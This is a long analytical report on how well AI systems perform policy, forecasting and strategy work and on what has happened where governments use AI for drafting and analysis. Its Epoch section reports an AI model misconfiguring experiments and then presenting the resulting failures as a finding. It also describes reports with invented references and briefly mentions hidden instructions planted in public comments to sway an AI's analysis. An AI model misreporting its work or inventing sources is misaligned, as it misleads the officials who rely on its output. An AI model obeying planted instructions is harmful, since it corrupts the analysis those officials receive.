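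### What has to happen for the help to arrive in time

Cotra's conditions for crunch time are that the window is long enough for people to notice it and that AI abilities arrive in a favourable order. These conditions suggest some of the factors behind Ord's probability.

Cotra described to 80,000 Hours an unlucky order in which AI capabilities could arrive. Perhaps the early systems can only help the next generation learn from fewer examples. Everyone might know that crunch time had begun, and even that six months were left, without having any AI that could analyse a treaty. Then the systems stumble on a design that quickly becomes a general superintelligence. Wiblin objected that a system with such narrow abilities isn't much of a threat. Cotra worries that the threat would come at the very end, with no useful stage before it. Wiblin added another bad order, in which AI that can design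 viruses comes before AI that understands medicine and society well enough to devise countermeasures.

Some recent progress suggests that AI may speed up AI research before it helps much with policy. In an essay for Forethought, James Tillman considers models that improve when they use far more computing on a task than they did in training. A company could use such a model to spend 10^24 operations on finding a more efficient learning algorithm, without first running many training tasks of the same size. Policy research would benefit later because small improvements there are harder to recognise. Tillman expects the method to spread to other subjects as AI systems learn to notice finer differences in quality, so the lag might be temporary, but even several months could use up all the time available for policy research.

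On the other hand, AI can already do one part of the ministry's work. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. He lists conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another, among the remaining challenges. The ministry needs many of these, such as whether its rival would build a secret site if the ministry signed.

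Cotra thinks the most likely reason for the companies' own version of the plan to fail is that they won't redirect enough AI labour. Competitors will be pressing them, and a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able human researchers might assign only 100 to safety. Questions about treaties or space law could get even fewer.

Each of these conditions lowers the chance that a particular question will get its hundredfold boost. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance of a long enough window, a 70% chance that AI is good at the right kind of work by then, and a 70% chance that someone with access devotes enough labour to the question. If the three are independent, the overall chance is about 39%, and today's work keeps around three-fifths of its value. To reach Ord's 90%, each condition would need a probability of about 97%. The conditions probably aren't independent, since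 a longer window gives the others more time to be met, so the overall chance could be higher than the product. Still, this helps explain why Ord finds 90% hard to reach for most questions.

Cotra predicts that AI will help and thinks people should plan for it, but she doesn't regard that help as guaranteed. She said the right response is often to specialise now in whatever will be hardest for AI when the time comes.

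### How well people have forecast the timing

Anyone who defers a question has to guess when AI will be able to help with it, and recent guesses about AI progress have been poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that their six-month predictions would have been fairly accurate if stretched to between six and 18 months.

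| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% (Todd's own forecast) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd's own forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

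The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a problem on that list, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He says his early errors came partly from being unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, which led him to forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one.

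Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. Todd puts it at 70–90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts anyone made. Naam, by contrast, compared popular extrapolations with internal data from OpenAI and Google and found that the extrapolations greatly exaggerated the length of real tasks AI could finish. Todd also thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

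These surprises came mostly in mathematics and programming, and nothing in Todd's table measures skill at strategy. If technical progress is faster than expected but AI's skill at strategy doesn't keep up, the ministry will face dangerous decisions sooner without getting AI help with them any earlier. It would then be a mistake to defer more questions after each mathematical breakthrough.

Political timing may be even harder to predict. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best AI forecasters earned their reputations on technical questions, and that politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture will increasingly decide how AI goes. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario for 2026 got most of the technology right and most of the politics wrong. Yet besides technical dates, the ministry needs political ones, such as when its rivals will be ready to negotiate.

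Ord concludes in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates, especially when deciding as a group how to spread their work. For the ministry, expecting AI help too early would be much worse than expecting it too late. If it prepares for ten years without AI help and the help comes in two, it will have wasted some salaries on questions that AI would have answered anyway. If it counts on help in two years and has to wait ten, it may have to sign treaties that last for decades without having studied them.

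## How well do AI systems perform on policy and strategy tasks?

The best current evidence on how well AI systems perform policy and strategy tasks comes from forecasting, where AI systems and skilled people answer the same questions and their accuracy can be compared once the outcomes are known. Evidence about other policy and strategy tasks is thinner, and comes mostly from small experiments, tests built around related professions, and one research institute's attempt to automate its own staff's work.

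### Forecasting world events

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments that pit AI forecasting bots against ten professional human forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions with answers due by May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public. The professionals answered 99 of these, and their forecasts were hidden from the bots. Metaculus then combined the ten bots that had done best on the other questions into one team, usually by taking their median forecast, and combined the professionals in the same way.

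The score compares the probabilities that the bot team and the professional team gave to the outcome that occurred. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability). If the professionals gave 60% to an event that happened and the bots gave it 54%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.54/0.60), or about −10.5. The last column below converts each season's average score into the probability the bots would have given to an event that happened and that the professionals put at 60%.

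| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports the summer figure. The gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really ahead (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points in each direction, so either team could be several points better. Still, the large gaps of 2025 have disappeared.

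The best individual people still do better than the best individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the averages were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

These results come from specialised systems. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several searches in parallel, some of them with GPT-5, and combines repeated forecasts. Metaculus also entered 65 simple bots, which typically gave a general-purpose model some news and a standard prompt. Only one of these finished in the top 20, and it used GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort. Alexander estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind the specialised ones, so officials who use a chatbot will probably get somewhat worse forecasts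 than those in the table.

Adding more bots to a team helped only at first. All 274 summer bots together scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the best ten. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did progressively worse until the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. The extra members were weaker forecasters, so these results are little evidence of how thousands of copies of one good system would perform. But they are a reason not to treat the number of AI systems that agree on an answer as a measure of its reliability.

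ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, produced a similar result on different questions. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, covers two kinds of question. Data questions are generated by software from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often require judgement about one-off events. AI systems matched the superforecasters on data questions in May. By July, a system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, a first for any AI system. In the overall ranking, the institute found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the entries by Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. Its announcement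 does not name the model versions behind those entries.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench compares steadily improving AI systems with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. The institute uses statistical extrapolation to account for the time difference, but admits this becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. This is a fair objection to ForecastBench, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus, whose professionals competed live. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) had also objected that people were declaring parity from the data questions alone, while superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. That objection is now much weaker, because Cassi closed the gap within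 three months.

ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for each market question, so an entrant can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic, found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had clearly beaten it. Cassi's system of 10 May and the superforecasters' median came closest. The ministry would often ask about things no market has priced, such as whether a particular government would accept inspections at four weeks' notice. ForecastBench provides little evidence of how well people or AI would do without the price.

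AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about 50 questions a season. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring, behind two people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held first place and five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer contest on 20 August. De Neufville works with Preseen, but the standings are public. With so few questions, luck has a large influence on who wins.

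The main advantage for a ministry may be price. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources, in under five minutes and for $8. Preseen's system said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question. Their agreement doesn't make any of them right. A human team would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks, whereas a ministry could buy a thousand forecasts at $8 each for $8,000.

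Most tournament questions carry small stakes (the spring prize pool was $50,000), but some AI forecasters also bet real money. One company founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Part of that success came from speed, because a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes and bet before anyone corrects them. The profit is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement on a single hard question.

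It is also unclear how much more forecasting can improve. Alexander quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, because much of what happens depends on chance and skilled people are already close to the limit. If AI forecasters kept improving at their recent rate, they would be well ahead of people within a year. Alexander considers both outcomes possible and thinks it will be clear in one or two years which is happening. The change between spring and summer was small and statistically insignificant, which is consistent with either outcome.

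### Forecasting the effects of a decision

Tournament questions have answers that become public within months, but the ministry would often be asking about rare events and the effects of its own decisions. In July, Alexander asked the two systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's 2.2%. He decided that such systems probably don't handle this kind of question well, but admitted he had an interest in thinking so because his movement is putting much of its effort into such a treaty. Nobody can settle this from the systems' records, because it would take several hundred comparable questions to tell a true rate of 1% from one of 2.2%, and there haven't been that many comparable treaties.

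Conditional forecasts, such as what a rival would do if the ministry signed, are closer to what a minister needs. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary forecasts, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional forecast was. The researchers he spoke to thought current systems were still worse than the best superforecasters, and expected a proper measurement within months. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts to customers.

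Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose an AI system forecasts that the rival state is much less likely to build a secret data centre if the ministry signs the agreement. This could be because the agreement deters cheating, or because the ministry will probably sign only if its intelligence service already thinks the rival is honest, in which case signing might change nothing. To separate the two explanations, the system could forecast the rival's behaviour under many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in whether the ministry signs. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations. No human team would work through them all, but at FutureSearch's price the forecasts would cost about $8,200.

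Alexander knew of at least one company trying something like this, but of no study of how well it works. Such a study is difficult because history can't be rerun. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows. This will show whether AI systems can tell causes from coincidences in a world with fixed rules. The game is simpler than real politics, since its players have no parliaments or intelligence services and everyone knows what counts as winning.

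Many of the ministry's questions would also be about AI itself, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Alexander notes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though in early summer even top human and AI forecasters had given it only a 5% chance of doing so that year.

### Experiments on business strategy

Companies also have to act before they know what their rivals will do, so business research offers some evidence on strategy. The journal *Strategy Science* devoted a special issue to the subject in 2026. Its introductory essay, *Can AI Do Strategy?*, sorts strategic questions into four levels, which fit the ministry's work fairly well:

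1. What will happen if things continue? (How many AI chips will the rival own next year?)
2. What happens if we do something familiar? (What would tighter export licences do?)
3. What would happen if we borrowed an idea from elsewhere? (Would inspections modelled on nuclear ones work for data centres?)
4. What would have to be true for something new to work? (How could two states inspect each other's chips without revealing any secrets?)

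The essay's clearest success for AI is at the first level. Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that machine-learning models trained on many past deals could outperform human decision-makers at predicting how the stock market would react when one company announced it was buying another. These models were built for one task, so the result is weak evidence about a general system such as Claude Fable 5.2. The market's reaction is also only an early estimate of whether a deal was wise, and the answer may take years to become clear. A ministry has no equivalent of a share price, and no archive of thousands of similar treaties to train a model on.

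Kanis and colleagues (2026) gave people strategic problems in conditions closer to an analyst's daily work, with some under time pressure and some given access to a language model. Those with the model considered more factors but thought about each in less depth. Time pressure reduced the number of factors people considered without reducing depth. Neither the model nor time pressure improved people's foresight, their ability to tell which course of action would turn out better. Kanis and colleagues propose that the model's suggestions may have overloaded people or left them feeling that the analysis wasn't theirs.

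This result should worry a ministry with five weeks and a lot of AI output to read. But the essay's summary doesn't name the model, and consulting a chatbot differs from using a group of agents that work for days and report back. The result is better evidence about how people use AI advice than about how good current AI strategists are.

The essay also draws on work from 2024 and 2025 in which language models generated and assessed business proposals about as well as experienced professionals, especially for start-ups. Newer models have since replaced those systems. The essay describes their strategies as plausible, but plausible strategies can still fail.

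Some contributors doubt that better models will help much. Teppo Felin argues that AI can't do strategy because it recombines patterns from the past, whereas a strategist has to work out how to bring about something new. A year ago, de Neufville had a similar doubt about forecasting, as he thought language models were poor at producing original insights at the edge of human knowledge. He dropped that doubt after they began solving important open problems in mathematics. His change of mind weakens the claim that such systems are inherently incapable of novelty, but it doesn't show whether they can invent a good treaty, which nobody can check the way mathematicians check a proof.

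The special issue is about firms, which mostly share the goal of making money. The minister's colleagues may disagree about whether the country should try to stay ahead in AI, and an experiment with a fixed goal can't show how an AI system would handle that disagreement.

### Research reports and professional work

Few tests have professionals grade AI-written policy reports. The closest recent substitute comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI and tried to automate its own employees' work in October. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: short research reports, research design, research on data centres, graphic design and interactive data tools (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would have, and one attempt at each task without human help.

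Epoch graded the AI systems' work against the standards it uses for its own staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it. If a report meets 13 of 20 criteria, someone who knows the subject still has to find the seven it missed.

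One of the mistakes would be easy to overlook. While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models. The ministry could run into the same problem if an AI searching for precedents failed to open a fifth of the relevant treaties and then told the minister only that precedents were rare.

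The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped basic charts from the test and partly automated them in its daily work.

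A newer round of tests had the same result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of general ability, so a model can lead on benchmarks and still produce work that an employer would send back.

These results may understate or overstate how well AI systems would do at policy work. The October summary gives no score for an employee's first attempt, and people's first drafts need revision too. The AI agents also had a single attempt without feedback, whereas a real office would let them respond to comments. But Epoch's tasks are easier to judge than the ministry's. Its researchers work largely from public data, broadly agree on what a good report looks like, and can grade one as soon as it is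 finished. Ministry advice may have to be defended in parliament, and it can take ten years to learn whether it was sound.

Legal work has more specialised tests, although they concentrate on what private clients pay for. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks, built with 14 specialist companies, that covers law, finance, cybersecurity and eight other fields. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first in November. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out government because they wanted to measure the fields where the most advanced models would make the greatest difference. That choice is sensible for tracking the market, but it means even a high score would show little about how well a model could draft a treaty.

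APEX-Agents, another benchmark, includes tasks written by corporate lawyers and management consultants. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* says that each task comes with a list of grading criteria and a set of files and applications, many of them irrelevant. Analysts do have to sort useful documents from useless ones, but about 90% of the tasks ask for a text response rather than a finished file. The tasks were also made harder using language models, and Epoch is unsure how far this took them from ordinary work. Corporate lawyers' clients have also usually decided what they want, while the ministry may need help working that out.

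### Asking useful questions

An AI forecaster can be accurate and still be no help if it answers the wrong question. In late 2025, Good Judgment asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to write forecasting questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, describes the faults he found:

- ChatGPT favoured questions about action by the United Nations, although Russia can veto anything in the Security Council.
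- Gemini wrote questions that assumed exact knowledge of casualties and positions, which nobody has during a war.
- Claude asked whether sanctions would pass a 50% threshold without explaining how to measure sanctions as a percentage.
- Grok often wrote questions that nobody could answer until long after the fighting, too late to help a policymaker.

These mistakes would matter to the ministry. A forecast of whether the rival will "comply with 90% of the agreement" is useless unless someone has specified how to measure compliance. The analysts would also learn little from asking whether a state will vote to condemn itself.

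Adler's exercise is a weak measure of current AI, though. He doesn't give the model versions, and newer models have since come out. He covered only one topic and reported no scores. He also writes forecasting questions for a living, and he expected the models to improve. In a fairer test, forecasters and officials would rate questions written by people and by current models without knowing which were which. Officials would have to rate usefulness as well as clarity, because a clear question, such as "Will the talks last more than three days?", may not matter.

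Epoch's more recent results suggest that part of the difficulty remained in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were among the models that could propose research directions but struggled to design informative experiments. The ministry needs a similar skill to turn "should we sign?" into questions whose answers could change its decision.

### Which jobs have evidence behind them

The eight jobs from the ministry's list differ widely in how well anyone has tested AI on them.

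| Job | Evidence that AI does it well | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Strong for public events within months, weak for the effects of decisions | Live tournaments, ForecastBench |
| Watching developments | Weak | Forecasting bots gather news well enough to make good forecasts |
| Comparing policy options | Weak | Early tests of conditional forecasts, business experiments |
| Drafting rules | Weak | Tests on small models and private legal work |
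| Analysing treaties | Weak | A mid-2025 test of finding planted legal flaws |
| Briefing a decision-maker | Weak | Epoch's short research reports |
| Preparing negotiations | Weak, and so far mostly unfavourable | Simulated bargaining between agents |
| Building scenarios | None on whether the scenarios are accurate | Demonstrations and simulations |

None of these tests measures how well AI systems choose the country's goals or decide which problem the ministry should spend its five weeks on. To score those choices, judges would first have to agree on the right answers, which ministers often dispute.

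A weak rating means nobody has shown good performance, so the AI may be better than the evidence suggests. The ministry could check this for some of these jobs with fairly little effort. It could take 20 policy questions that its own staff answered last year, remove the answers, and have several current models write reports using only documents available at the time. Senior officials would then grade the AI reports alongside the originals without knowing which were which. Running the test on a secure system would let the ministry include classified files, which public benchmarks can't. The exercise would take a few weeks of senior officials' time, so the ministry would have to run it before the five-week deadline arrived.

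## What has happened where governments already use AI for drafting and analysis?

Governments already use AI for several of the ministry's eight jobs, mainly for analysing public comments, drafting rules and preparing reports. In these cases, unlike in benchmarks, officials have to check the output before a deadline and answer for its mistakes. The most careful measurements come from Britain and cover a fairly modest task.

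### Sorting public comments

When a British department consults the public about a policy, it may receive more than 100,000 responses. Analysts usually read a sample first and list the themes. They then read the rest and record which themes each response mentions. This can take months and cost up to £100,000, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The Incubator, a government team that builds AI products, made Consult, a tool that does both steps. Officials approve or edit the list of themes before Consult sorts the responses.

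The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits by the Department for Work and Pensions. In the main phase, reviewers checked 70,738 responses and left the themes chosen by the AI tool Consult unchanged for 73% of them. When reviewers changed the themes, they added them almost three times as often as they removed them. When themes were ranked by how often people mentioned them, these changes moved each common theme by only half a place on average.

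The Incubator also measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score falls when Consult misses a theme or adds one that the reviewer rejects. For example, if Consult finds themes A and B in a response and the reviewer finds A, B and C, the score is 0.8. Consult's average score against a reviewer was 0.816, higher than the average of 0.710 between two reviewers.

The reviewers' agreement with Consult isn't strong evidence that it is more reliable than a person, because every reviewer began with Consult's answer on the screen. Suppose two editors correct the same draft, and each changes a different quarter of the sentences. Each edited version differs from the draft in a quarter of its sentences, but the two versions differ from each other in half. The draft agrees with each version more than the versions agree with each other simply because both editors started from it.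 The median check also took only 19 seconds, which isn't long to form an independent view.

The UK Department for Transport built its own consultation analysis tool, CAT, with the Alan Turing Institute. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compares CAT's answers with those of people who hadn't seen them, and with researchers' corrections to CAT's answers on live consultations.

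| Test | Did reviewers see the AI's answer first? | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures (Scotland) | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| CAT, tests during development | No | 0.75 |
| CAT, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |

Part of the gap between CAT's two scores may come from reviewers accepting answers they wouldn't have given themselves. But the live test also used different questions and probably better software, so nobody can tell how large that part is. The lower score is still respectable, because where the department could make the comparison, CAT generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other.

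CAT was worse at finding the themes in the first place. Without human help, it found 124 of the 165 themes people had listed, and half of its own themes matched nothing on their lists. The extra themes could be points that people missed, minor points or inventions, and the department didn't work out how many there were of each. In live use, officials therefore read a random sample of responses to look for missing themes. For a consultation with 5,000 responses, the department's calculator gives a sample of about 120, assuming 15 themes that each appear in at least 5% of responses.

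A theme that appears in 5% of responses has a 0.2% chance of being missed by a sample of 120 (0.95^120). The chance is 30% for a theme in 1% of responses and about 98% for a point that only one person makes. That point might still matter a great deal to the ministry. For example, one engineer might explain how to hide a data centre from satellites while a thousand other people write that a treaty costs too much.

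CAT produces a separate list of rare points, and officials kept most of those it suggested. But if it misses one, the officials probably will too. They also couldn't use the model's confidence to decide where to look, because it was almost total for every sorting decision the department examined, including some that reviewers considered wrong. The department is also studying whether someone could hide instructions in a response to influence the AI's analysis, which a rival state would have good reason to try.

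### Drafting rules

In January 2026, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, and a complex rule can take years to write. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said "We want good enough," according to notes of a meeting with colleagues. He told them that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft, and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days.

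At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. He gave it a topic from the audience, and it produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the actual regulatory text seemed to be missing. Another got the impression that the staff's job would become proofreading. The department had fewer people to do this, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

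A lawyer would notice at once that a draft has no legal text, but would find it much harder to spot a plausible clause that conflicts with an older statute, because that requires knowing about a law the draft never mentions. ProPublica found one real use of the system, on an aviation rule that the department had not yet published. The case is therefore better evidence of what the department's leaders wanted than of what the AI achieved.

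Other American agencies have mostly started with smaller tasks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use AI to analyse public comments, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. In the same piece, former officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI. The Treasury has gone further, with a tool that drafts documents and picks out regulations to repeal, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

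*Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) repeats a student advocacy group's allegation, made in a legal complaint, that the Education Department used AI both to review comments and to respond to them. Skerry writes for Public Citizen, which opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. If the allegation is true, the department may have answered objections that no official had thought about, whereas the British tools leave the reply to people.

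The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 it announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office and an AI system to help draft, develop and implement laws. According to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*, the system would also suggest updates to legislation, and officials projected that it could speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. That projection did not cover the quality of the laws. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* still described the system as a vision after the government presented a white paper on it in January 2026.

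### Invented sources

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department published the review on 4 July 2025. In August, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, pointed out multiple errors. A corrected version on 3 October removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), and Deloitte admitted that it had used AI.

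According to The Greens' party press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, the finance department told a Senate hearing that it had learned of the errors from the media and that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", but did not mention AI. Anyone who tried to check the main findings would have wasted time looking for sources that didn't exist. The invented references don't prove that those findings were wrong, and the employment department had already begun to act on the urgent ones.

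A similar problem reached an American court in August 2026. The US Department of Health and Human Services had cited research to support new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the changes, partly because some of the studies appeared not to exist (HealthDay, 2026). Of the seven articles the department cited, two appeared to be made up and three more had faulty citations, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies*. The judge called such errors a hallmark of AI-generated citations, but that is his inference and doesn't establish that the department used AI.

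These two cases show that an organisation can skip even easy checks. Anyone can search for an article and learn in a minute or two whether it exists. Checking whether a real article supports the claim takes much longer, and noticing that the report ignores the best evidence against its conclusion takes longer still. If nobody did the first check, probably nobody did the others. The cases can't show how often such errors happen, because a report with sound references rarely makes the news.

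### How foresight teams use AI

Strategic foresight is probably the existing profession closest to strategy research. Its practitioners help governments and companies prepare for several possible futures. In mid-2025, the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 of them in 55 countries. The Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* reports that two-thirds already used AI. Most used it early in a project, to search for signs of change, group them and summarise the results. Fewer used it to suggest scenarios or challenge their own ideas, and only a few teams had agents that continuously collect and analyse information.

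When asked about the benefits, 39% of respondents named time saved, 17% data processing, 12% new ideas and 10% help with scenarios. Only 7% named better quality or wider scope, but respondents seem to have given one main benefit each, so others may also have seen some improvement in quality. Still, many found the AI's material shallow or derivative and were unsure which parts they could rely on. They also worried that its dependence on Western, English-language sources could hide early signs of change elsewhere.

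Practitioners spend some of the time they save checking the AI's output. The survey describes a risk that they will spend more time on this than on imagining futures, and several feared losing their own skills. Government teams were especially cautious because much of their material is confidential. The survey records opinions about tools from mid-2025, so it is better evidence of how the profession works with AI than of what current systems could do for it.

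### Time saved and better policy

The most impressive savings come from the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry for the British government. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. At the disability-benefits reviewers' pace of 19 seconds per response, the experts could have checked about 4,200 responses in that time, or 8% of the total. Checking all of them would have taken more than 260 hours. Much of the saving therefore depends on trusting the tool with responses that nobody checks, although the commission's team did review stakeholders' responses in detail by hand.

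The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50–70% of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation and has saved about 15,000 hours of work so far. The estimate of hours assumes that people would otherwise have rigorously analysed every response, although departments sometimes analyse only a sample of a large consultation. The gains look smaller for general office work. A trial of Microsoft Copilot found that it could save an official two weeks a year, or around 4% of a working year. That is far below the hundredfold increase in research capacity that would justify leaving questions for later.

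None of these figures measures whether the resulting policy was better. The F1 scores come closest, since a minister who gets the wrong summary of public opinion may make a worse decision, but they only measure whether the AI sorts comments as people do. The UK government credits Consult with helping to speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. To find out whether Consult also improved that decision, someone would have to know what the commission would have recommended without it, and wait years to see how the water companies behave. Two teams could provide part of the answer sooner by handling the same consultation, one with AI analysis and one without, and having their work graded blind. The ministry could also use blind grading to test AI-written reports.

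These cases also all happened at an ordinary pace, which gave outsiders time to find mistakes. Australia's corrected report came 13 weeks after the original, and the employment department's page for it, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (DEWR, 2025), records another correction the following February. The ministry has only five weeks, so a similar error could shape its decision before anyone noticed. Some decisions are also harder to reverse. Australia could replace its report and an American court could suspend the grant conditions, but a state that has let foreign inspectors into its data centres can't take back what they learned there.

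The cases are weaker evidence about what AI could contribute during an intelligence explosion. Most of the detailed tests date from 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. Also, in the British cases, people chose the question and AI then did one step of an established procedure, whereas the ministry would be asking AI for a policy in a situation with few precedents.

There may also be too little time to test tools as slowly as Britain has. In May 2025, the Scottish Government became the first to use Consult on a live consultation. In September 2026, the Incubator was still testing the tool on a small number of consultations and planned a wider rollout for 2027. If models were improving several times faster than a year earlier, as in the ministry's emergency, a model could be obsolete long before a trial like this ended.

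## Why is governance and strategy research hard to automate?

When an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can confirm that every step follows from earlier ones, so people can accept the proof without trusting the AI. Software can check much less about a clause the ministry might want in its treaty, such as "Either party may inspect any site with more than 16 H100s at 48 hours' notice." It can confirm that the treaty defines "site", but it can't establish whether inspectors would find anything, whether the rival would sign, or whether 48 hours is long enough to drive the chips somewhere else.

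David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) lists five properties that determine how quickly AI automates a research task. The paper is about alignment research, but the same properties explain why the proof is easier to automate than the clause.

| Property | Formal proof | Treaty clause |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check? | Yes, software does it | Only the wording |
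| Well specified? | Yes, there is one statement to prove | No, the parties want different things from it |
| Speed of feedback | Usually minutes | Years, or never |
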